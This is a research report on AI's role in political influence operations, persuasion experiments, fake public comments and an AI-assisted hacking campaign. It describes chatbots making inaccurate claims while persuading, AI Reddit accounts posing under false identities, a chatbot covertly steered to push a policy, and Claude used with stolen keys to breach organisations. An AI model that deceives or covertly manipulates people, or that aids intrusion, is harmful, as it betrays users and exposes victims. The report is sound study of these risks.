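Another false front, which OpenAI had exposed in August, did much worse. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Constantinescu's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles OpenAI examined were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the institute. Some associated Telegram channels had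 10,000 to 20,000 followers, but the campaign's overall reach was limited. The Social Research Center, by contrast, published mostly original work by staff whom its controllers had deceived. Those employees may not explain the difference in results, because the Lima episode did not depend on them.

### What the ratings compare

OpenAI rated all of the operations in this table. "Bogus Bylines" has two rows because the company rated its articles and its comments separately.

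| Operation | Actor and size | Output | Channel | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and tariffs | Accounts linked to China, size unknown | Social media posts and cartoons | Fake accounts | One |
| "Bogus Bylines", comments | Probably a commercial firm in Iran | Batches of comments in English and Persian | Social media accounts | Two |
| Rybar | Russian network with a large following | Batches of posts in three languages | Its own channels and apparently unconnected accounts | Three, top end |
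| Rudnev campaign | For-hire actor in Pakistan and Russian speakers in several countries | Short articles and comments | New Facebook pages, then regional news sites | Four, low end |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin" | One ChatGPT user with a manager, probably in Russia | 53 articles found under the name | African news sites | Four, low end |
| "Bogus Bylines", articles | Probably a commercial firm in Iran | Almost 100 articles by seven invented journalists | About a dozen news and opinion sites | Four |
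| "Dark Clark" | Russian group with paid staff | Forged documents, audio and a forged email | Schools, news outlets and a politician | Five |

OpenAI concludes from the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years that those that got their content into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. "Bogus Bylines" is the best single example, because the same people, using the same model, did better with articles than with comments. The comparison is loose, though, since a long article on the war and a one-line reply are different things to read.

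The scale itself produces part of the pattern. An operation enters Category Four when mainstream media carry its message, however few people read it. Godsin's articles therefore rank above a Rybar tweet with over 150,000 views, although nobody has published readership figures for the African sites. The categories show that a message crossed from one kind of outlet to another, but they are a poor guide to how many people saw it, especially between Three and Four, where a regional website that prints whatever it receives can raise an operation by a category.

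Category Four matters somewhat beyond its definition, because people tend to trust a news site more than an unknown account, and other reporters can pick up the site's stories, as they did after the school event in Lima. A small actor with a decent article and a willing editor can get a rating that 1,000 fake accounts rarely reach. Dishonest operators compete with honest ones for those editors' attention, and both can now write fluently.

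### What the companies cannot see

OpenAI and Anthropic know a great deal about how their customers produce content, but much less about its effects. They can see drafts, translations, managers' feedback and daily quotas that no outsider would normally find. To find the published text, however, OpenAI's investigators have to search public websites like anyone else, and they miss what operators rewrite or post in private groups. Operators' own reports give some evidence of effects, but operators have reason to exaggerate to their bosses, as the "Dark Clark" reports showed. Nobody has surveyed the readers of Godsin's articles, so his influence on African opinion could be nil or considerable.

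The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse." A list of notable cases probably exaggerates the skill of the average abuser. OpenAI disclosed 30 operations in two and a half years, or one a month worldwide, and no one outside the company knows how many others it banned without disclosing them.

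However, careful operators are less likely to appear in the reports, and they may also be the more effective ones. Linvill pointed out that the "Dark Clark" operators drew attention to themselves by having ChatGPT write up their secret work, which helped get them caught.

A larger gap is that the reports leave out honest users. An exile movement that openly uses Claude to translate its leaflets, or a village campaign that has ChatGPT draft a petition, breaks no rule, so no investigator writes it up. Both the historical cases and the threat reports are selected samples, since historians remember Luther and Khomeini because they won, and the reports cover people who deceived somebody and got caught. The reports are therefore useful for studying fake accounts and false bylines, but they can't show whether language models help small actors in general.

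Some deceptive work looks the same as honest work to someone who sees only the chat. OpenAI (2025) described a Russian operation, probably run by a marketing company, that had returned after an earlier ban. It promoted a news brand aimed at Africa and also wrote advertisements for commercial clients, including unlicensed gambling sites. A request for a cheerful paragraph about a news website would not, on its own, have given an investigator any reason to object.

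The companies have an interest in what they publish. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI was not a neutral party when it exposed a foreign campaign against data centres, since it had sought hundreds of millions of dollars to build them. OpenAI did not claim that foreigners were behind Americans' opposition, and its low rating of the campaign implied that they were not. But low ratings also suit a company whose product the operators used, and the man who devised the scale works for OpenAI. The rating of "Dark Clark" as OpenAI's first Category Five counts somewhat against the suspicion that its ratings are self-serving, since a company that wanted only to reassure people would be unlikely to announce it.

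Finally, a company can see only how its own models are used. The user behind Godsin also worked with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already described operators who moved between models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers, as Dougan does and as a Chinese police operation did for part of its work, leaves no chats for a company to read. If technically skilled operators are the most likely to do this, the published cases will increasingly describe less skilled ones.

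These gaps matter less when the first tip comes from elsewhere. OpenAI began investigating the Godsin articles after a lead from Meta, which could see the Facebook pages and who managed them. When Anthropic published details of an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI recognised the people behind it as users it had banned the year before. In March 2026, seven months before OpenAI's disclosure, fact-checkers at Lupa Media examined one of the false stories about Ecuador. NBC News counted the false bylines at Middle East Monitor. Each of these sources started from published material, so it could in principle have caught an operation that used a self-hosted model. The BBC and Clemson University exposed DCWeekly this way.

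Outside tips are also biased, because they usually begin with something visible, such as a network of linked pages or a story that has spread far enough for someone to complain. A person who runs a private model, writes persuasive messages to a few hundred people and draws no complaints would escape both the AI companies and the fact-checkers. The disclosures include no estimate of how many such people there are, and the number can't be inferred from the low ratings of the operations that were caught.

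## Experiments in which AI argues with voters

The Rudnev pages had plenty of text and hardly any readers. A few readers might be enough, though, if AI changed the minds of a large share of them. In the incinerator example, ten of the leaflet's 500 readers came to the council meeting. If one in five had come, there would have been a hundred. Since 2025, researchers have run large experiments to see how far AI can raise that share, and in most of them it clearly persuades people. But the researchers paid nearly all the participants to take part.

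### How a persuasion trial works

Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people and ask each of them to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that their town should ban cars from its centre. A computer picks 500 at random to talk to an AI that argues for the ban. The other 500, the control group, talk to the same AI about gardening. Both groups start with an average rating of 50. Afterwards the first group averages 60 and the control group 52, so

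effect = 60 − 52 = 8 points

The researchers subtract the control group's 52 rather than the original 50 because some people's ratings change when they answer the same question twice. Since the computer assigned people to the groups at random, the argument is the only systematic difference between the groups.

An effect of 8 points on the 0-to-100 scale is an average, so it doesn't show how many people switched sides. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten by 80, and someone who moves from 20 to 28 still opposes the ban. Other researchers count supporters. If 55% of the first group and 42% of the control group support the ban afterwards, the effect is 13 percentage points, or 13 extra supporters for every 100 conversations. A campaign can use that figure directly, but it can't be compared with an effect on the 0-to-100 scale.

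### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Early trials tested single messages. Text written by GPT-3 raised Americans' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2% to 4%, according to Summerfield and colleagues (2024) in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*. In later trials, people could argue back to the AI.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, producing 76,977 responses. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges over nine minutes. In the average condition, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

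In the British trials, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. This supports the objection that a chatbot can do something a leaflet can't. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did not find interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British trials probably deserve more weight because they were large enough to measure a gap of three points precisely.

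Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.43 points on average. Telling models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence made a bigger difference. Those models moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

However, many of the AI's claims were inaccurate. Across all the conversations, an automated check that the researchers had compared with the work of professional fact-checkers rated 81% of claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points. In those conditions the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, while in the average condition it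 made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. This works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The falsehoods do not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the team told a large Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. An honest campaign could therefore correct its chatbot's claims and probably lose little persuasiveness. But somebody would need to check 22 claims per conversation, and small campaigns are short of staff.

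The team also tested whether someone without access to the best models could catch up. A small open-weight Llama model moved opinion by about 6 points. The researchers then trained a second model to predict which reply would sway a person most, and had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect to about 9 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. But the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 conversations with participants. If each conversation cost two dollars in fees, collecting them would cost over $110,000. A lone activist is more likely to download a better model someone else has trained.

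### Voters in three countries

Opinions about policies may be easier to change than choices between candidates. In a *Nature* paper published in December 2025, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested whether AI could change candidate preferences around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 American citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Each then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for one of the two.

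The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump bot moved more than two points towards him. Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The shifts were larger among the roughly 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarises this study and the *Science* trials together and reports shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters in many cases.

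The effects in the United States may have been smaller because most voters had settled opinions of Trump and Harris long before the conversations. If so, they might help a new party with an unfamiliar candidate more than a party with a famous one. The experiments did not test this, since all the candidates came from major parties.

In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right, although the researchers had instructed them to stick to facts. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the study provides little evidence about covert campaigning.

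### Advertisements, debaters and canvassers

How much a chatbot helps a campaign depends on what the campaign would otherwise use. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with campaign videos in two experiments with more than 10,000 people and found them about equally persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the videos. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the median chatbot wrote over 600 words, so part of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.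 An instruction to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models less so, so the British finding about facts does not hold for every model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants held text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which. On the 0-to-100 scale, AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

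The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply within a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits on length and speed cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

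This is a large saving for a group that cannot hire persuaders. The study paid its canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 per 14-minute conversation, whereas Chen and colleagues' 2025 chatbot cost about five US cents per conversation to run. But the advantage may be smaller where small groups are strongest. The persuaders in these trials were strangers to the participants, and AI may not beat a trusted friend or neighbour. When Thomas Blarer came home from Wittenberg to argue for the Reformation in Konstanz, he was arguing with people who knew him.

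Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining effect suggests that participants had not simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that held its conversations in January for a November election would keep about a seventh of its gains.

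### Getting supporters to act

Many small campaigns only need people who already agree with them to sign something or turn up. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 adults in the UK to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they opened a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

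A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The arguments that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies at raising support for a petition, but the worst at getting people to sign it. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while most signatures came from people who already supported it.

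This is the most encouraging laboratory result for small actors, who often have sympathisers but no staff to contact them. But signing a petition is much easier than spending an evening at a council meeting, and the researchers think that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users rather than paid participants. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview without telling the forum, which has almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to challenge it, and users award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

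Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. For each post, commercial and open-weight models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner, and an account posted it after a delay of about 15 minutes. In one version, a model also guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. These personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies without the guesses, so personalisation again added little. Replies from a model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments earned a delta 9% of the time, and ordinary users' comments about 3%.

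The percentages probably overstate the accounts' success. They cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the team discarded posts that were later deleted. The Decoder counts 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which is still more than double the human rate. The human rate also includes hasty replies from passing visitors, and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. A comparison with the forum's regulars is more informative, and the two best AI versions outperformed at least 98% of those users.

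The accounts also used false identities, posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some users may have deferred to this invented experience. The results are therefore a better guide to what a dishonest operator could achieve than to what an honest campaign could.

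The study never appeared in a journal. After it became public, critics objected that the forum's users had not consented. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes Reddit's top lawyer, who called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The university said that it was investigating and that the results would not be published. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but said that the lead researcher had received a warning.

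The objections were about consent, not errors in the data, so the withdrawal is no reason to think the figures are false. But it leaves other researchers with little to check beyond an extended abstract written while the experiment was still running. The draft is fair evidence that AI can change the minds of people who are not in a survey, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens.

Even if the rates are right, r/changemyview gave the researchers a ready audience. Its users had asked strangers to argue with them and were likely to read the replies. The 137 deltas also came from posts on whatever subjects people raised over four months. A campaign on a single issue, such as an incinerator or even immigration, would find far fewer posts to answer.

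### Persuasion in everyday use

Few voters would spend 14 minutes talking to a political chatbot without being paid. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much this matters. They imagined a company that secretly instructs its popular chatbot to promote a policy, not a small political actor.

Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to spend eight weeks with a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy. The covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500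 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth the size of the open one.

Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered its argument, even though the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week and added economic news to the site to create openings. Among participants who did encounter it, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's, perhaps because a typical covert conversation included 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in a typical open one. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to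 recommend it.

Chatbots get few chances to persuade voters in everyday conversations. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude, and only about one conversation in 10,000 asked for advice on how to vote, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. If a company with millions of users would struggle to persuade voters this way, a small party has little chance. It can openly offer voters its own chatbot, but then it has to get them to use it.

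### What a persuaded voter costs

The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues put a price on bringing them. The basic sum is

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their view

In the first experiment, a chatbot and a video each raised support for the tuition policy by about 5 percentage points a month later. The cost of reaching people differed greatly between the two, so the researchers estimated it separately for each.

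For advertisements, Chen and colleagues used a price of $50 per 1,000 showings of a YouTube video that viewers cannot skip, or 5 cents a showing. People watch less carefully at home than in an experiment, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the laboratory effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. One per cent of the 5-point laboratory effect is 0.05 points, or one viewer in 2,000, so persuading one viewer costs $100.

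They compared three ways of finding people to talk to a chatbot. Meta advertisements costing $199.74 produced 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. Offering a $1 reward lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation. On Prolific, a website for paid study participants, a conversation would cost about $2.39. If one conversation in 20 produces a lasting supporter, as in the experiment, each persuaded voter would cost about $48 to $74.

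| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Share of laboratory effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 14% | $7 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |
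| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 14% | $341 |

Chen and colleagues compared $100 for the advertisement with $48 to $74 for the chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports almost the same range from the journal version. The chatbot looks cheaper only because the calculation cuts the advertisement's effect by 99% and doesn't reduce the chatbot's. The two rows at 14% instead use the experts' median answer for how much of its effect the advertisement keeps. In those rows, advertisements cost about a seventh as much as the cheapest chatbot, even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect. Against the $100 advertisement, the chatbot has to keep between about half and three-quarters of its effect to stay cheaper.

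It is reasonable to treat the chatbot and the video somewhat differently, since a person who types replies to a chatbot is paying attention and a person waiting for a video may not be. But Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta, so counting the chatbot's full effect is too generous. Newer models would narrow the gap. If they were still about one and a half times as persuasive as videos on immigration a month later, the chatbot's cost would fall to between $32 and $49, still several times $7.

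Small campaigns are also limited by how few people respond. Of 8,253 Meta users who saw the advertisement with the reward, 73 (0.9%) exchanged at least two statements with the chatbot. At the same response rate, an advertisement that reached all 10,000 adults in a council ward would lead to about 88 conversations. If one in 20 conversations won a new supporter, the campaign would gain about four. An AI agent that found and kept its own audience would change this estimate, but none of these experiments tested one.

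The same 88 conversations look more useful to a campaign that wants signatures. At the rates in the petition experiments, they would produce 11 to 17 extra signatures, and more if the campaign approached its own sympathisers instead of the whole ward. But a volunteer could also talk to 88 people by phone in a week or two, so the chatbot adds most for a group that has a list of supporters and nobody free to call them, such as an exile movement whose members live in several time zones.

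## Actions that need no audience: public comments, letters to legislators and hacking

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must normally invite public comments and answer the significant ones, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignores a serious objection. Many state and local bodies have similar procedures. Someone who submits a comment therefore doesn't have to find an audience first, as a campaign trying to persuade voters does. This means a small actor who can't write a good comment has more to gain from a language model here than on social media.

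A single well-informed public comment may point out a flaw in a proposed rule that the agency has to fix. Thousands of comments may convince officials that the public opposes the rule, although agencies are not supposed to count comments as votes. A language model can help write both kinds of comment, but a mass campaign also needs thousands of names to put on its comments.

### Net neutrality, 2017

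In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. These barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. An investigation that the New York Attorney General published in 2021 found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, Law&Crime reported. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* quotes the investigation's opening case, a comment supporting repeal submitted in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

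Millions of the fake comments came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*. The industry, which was not a small actor, spent about $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million comments, or roughly 50 cents each. The money went to lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketers. They were supposed to find people willing to put their names to a comment, but they made up the consent. Three of them agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

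A 19-year-old college student on the other side of the argument nearly matched the industry on his own, filing more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. His software submitted them under invented names and addresses, and he barely had to write anything. In 2017 the data firm Emprata, working for an industry group, counted about 7.75 million comments with disposable email addresses and nearly identical wording, which were almost certainly his.

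The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 by three votes to two. The student's comments had no visible effect, and the industry's probably had little, because the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, had proposed the repeal and already had a majority. According to the Attorney General, the industry wanted the comments to give Pai political cover.

Lone actors could produce comments in bulk before language models existed, but the comments were easy to recognise as fakes. In 2021, Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught one such scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI would make it possible to generate genuine-looking comments.

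### Early tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, had already tested this in October 2019. He adapted GPT-2, the erratic model that OpenAI had at first withheld, to write comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. Over four days his software submitted 1,001 comments to the federal website, more than half of the 1,810 the government received. Weiss then told officials what he had done and withdrew them. When he asked survey participants whether sample comments came from a person or a machine, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. He published the results as *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019).

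The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,100 state legislators in 2020 for their study *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023). The emails covered six subjects, including gun control, policing and taxes. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. On three subjects, legislators replied to both kinds at rates too similar to tell apart. On the other three, the reply rate for GPT-3's emails was about 2 percentage points lower on average.

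Both models are now very old. A current one would probably get as many replies as the students did, and might get more, since recent models out-argue professional canvassers in text. But a reply to a constituent is only a courtesy, and neither experiment measured whether an official changed a decision. Weiss showed that a government website would accept machine-written comments and that readers could not tell them from human-written ones. Officials at the Medicaid agency might have given 1,001 opinions little weight regardless of who wrote them.

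### Southern California's gas appliance rules

In June 2025, before a close vote, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, received more than 20,000 emails opposing two proposed rules. Most items on its board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The district's staff had spent about two years on the rules, which were meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have had to meet a target of 30% zero-emission sales in 2027, rising to 90% by 2036, and pay a fee for gas appliances sold beyond the limit. The staff expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

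A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company but did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid or how much. Klink is also a partner in a large lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, which owns Southern California Gas. The gas company publicly opposed the rules. This does not prove that Sempra paid, but the campaign was clearly not the work of a small actor. Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, still presented it as an underdog's victory in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*.

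It isn't certain that a language model wrote any of the emails. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Clevinger says CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages but did not use them in this campaign. A Sierra Club adviser who supported the rules said he was highly sceptical of the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district's staff found the emails suspect after examining their language and metadata, but did not conclude that AI had written them.

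Clevinger told Campaigns & Elections that his company had contacted more than half a million people from its database, which he called "grueling work at times". The campaign produced about one email for every 25 people contacted. Klink added that the district amended its proposals halfway through, so the company had to start again and collected three times as many emails in the second round. That would mean about 5,000 in the first round and 15,000 in the second. On this account, the campaign depended on its means of distribution, a large list of people and the money to contact them, though a model might have saved some time on the wording.

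The other possibility is that somebody sent emails under people's names without asking them. The staff contacted 172 of the supposed authors, and five replied. Two had sent an email, and three knew nothing about it. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were forged. Even if the five were a random sample, the forged share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They may not be random, because someone who discovers a forged email has more reason to answer than someone who remembers sending a real one.

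Other details also raise suspicion. Several emails came from one CiviClick address but carried different people's names, and one thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. The shared address may be innocent, since advocacy software can send messages for people who have agreed to it. The mistaken thanks seem less likely to have come from a concerned resident, although a careless template could have produced them.

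### Did the emails change the vote?

The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Clevinger said his side had "won by one vote", but one changed vote would have produced a six-six tie, so the supporters needed to win over two opponents. A well-organised campaign could plausibly have swayed two votes. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, and Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) also says they had some influence. The agency's spokeswoman said she could not comment on whether they had.

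The members had many other reasons to vote no. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), written three days after the vote by someone who had watched the whole six-hour meeting, attributes the result to misleading claims by the gas company and its allies and does not mention the emails. The US attorney for the region had threatened to challenge the rules in court. Klink himself listed almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents, and most of the board's members are local politicians. One member, Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, said in a statement from his office that the rules would have put a financial burden on homeowners and small businesses. Another, Carlos Rodriguez, spoke of voters at home who wanted to "run him out of town". The emails may have added to that impression, but angry people at his council meetings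 would have the same effect.

Klink and Clevinger sell campaigns like this one, so their claim to have tipped the vote is weak evidence. The insiders had less to gain, but they were guessing at what other people were thinking. Settling the question would require evidence that the members who received the emails voted differently from how they had intended to vote before the campaign, and no one has published a record of those intentions.

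A smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area is just as hard to judge. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company sent regulators at least 85 letters about similar rules on water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. In spring 2026 the regulators' staff recommended delaying the rules by a year. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but the council has not said what the money was for. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle they had never sent the letters carrying their names. The software company advertises its use of AI, but the coalition behind the letters says it used none, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

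If 85 letters can help delay a rule, small groups could already influence a local agency with little effort, since three or four volunteers could write that many over a weekend. Their main difficulty would be knowing that a decision was coming and persuading 85 real people to sign. The Bay Area Council employs people who follow the regulators' work, and its members have a financial reason to pay attention. Most residents do not learn about such rules until the regulators have adopted them.

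### Objections from people who already want to object

A language model is more useful to someone who has a real objection but doesn't know how to express it in a form that officials must take seriously. Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, England, estimated that they spent hundreds of hours trying to understand the planning system when they opposed the conversion of a building near their home into a mosque. They then set up Objector, an AI service that reads a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objection by likely importance, and drafts letters and speeches. They advertise "policy-backed objections in minutes", according to a Guardian report quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a Californian bill.

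English councils are supposed to judge an objection on planning grounds, such as traffic or loss of daylight, and not by how many people send it. Objectors therefore need expertise, which is scarce, and planning consultants are expensive. The residents fighting the incinerator would gain more from one letter showing that the developer had underestimated lorry traffic than from another 5,000 leaflets. They would still have to check the letter, because a model can misstate a planning policy as easily as a fact about immigration.

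No one has counted the applications that such letters have defeated. Any advantage may shrink as more people use the same tools, because a developer can have a model answer each objection, and councils will have more to read without more staff. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, suggests that governments could eventually use AI to summarise and analyse public feedback. A council that did this might group a hundred similar letters into one point, so objectors would gain from making a new argument but not from sending more copies.

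California's legislature tried to separate AI systems that submit comments themselves from AI that helps people comment. Its bill, which became law in September 2026 according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from the "persons" entitled to comment. A legislative committee acknowledged that AI also helps people take part who otherwise could not, including people with disabilities.

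### A lone hacktivist with Claude

Hackers can bypass officials. In spring 2026 one French-speaking person used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, along with companies that supplied their software. The person got into the systems of at least 14 of the 42 organisations. Anthropic describes the person as a hacktivist, meaning someone who hacks for political reasons, but does not name the political movement the person targeted.

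The stolen data came to between 12 and 26 gigabytes. It included records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and students' applications, some from minors. About 140,000 records from a company that manages political campaigns included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a search engine that combined the new material with tens of millions of entries from older leaks, including national health identifiers. The hacktivist put it on the dark web, which hides who runs a site. Anyone who found it could look up people connected with the movement by name.

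The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on access keys stolen from Claude's paying customers, so the computing was free and the activity was mixed in with the customers' own use.

Anthropic presents the campaign as an example of uplift, and the gain looks large by its measures of speed, scale and depth. One person handled dozens of targets in a short time and wrote the software to organise what they stole. Anthropic judges that, even a year earlier, attacking many victims at once would have needed many skilled operators. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats that comparison.

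The investigators could see the hacktivist's work with Claude in detail, so there is little doubt that the model did much of it. They know less about what the person could have done alone. The hacktivist wrote a specialised program to find the stolen keys, which suggests some skill, and there is no record of the person's attacks before AI. Anthropic publishes only its most notable cases, so one success in three does not show how often an average activist would succeed.

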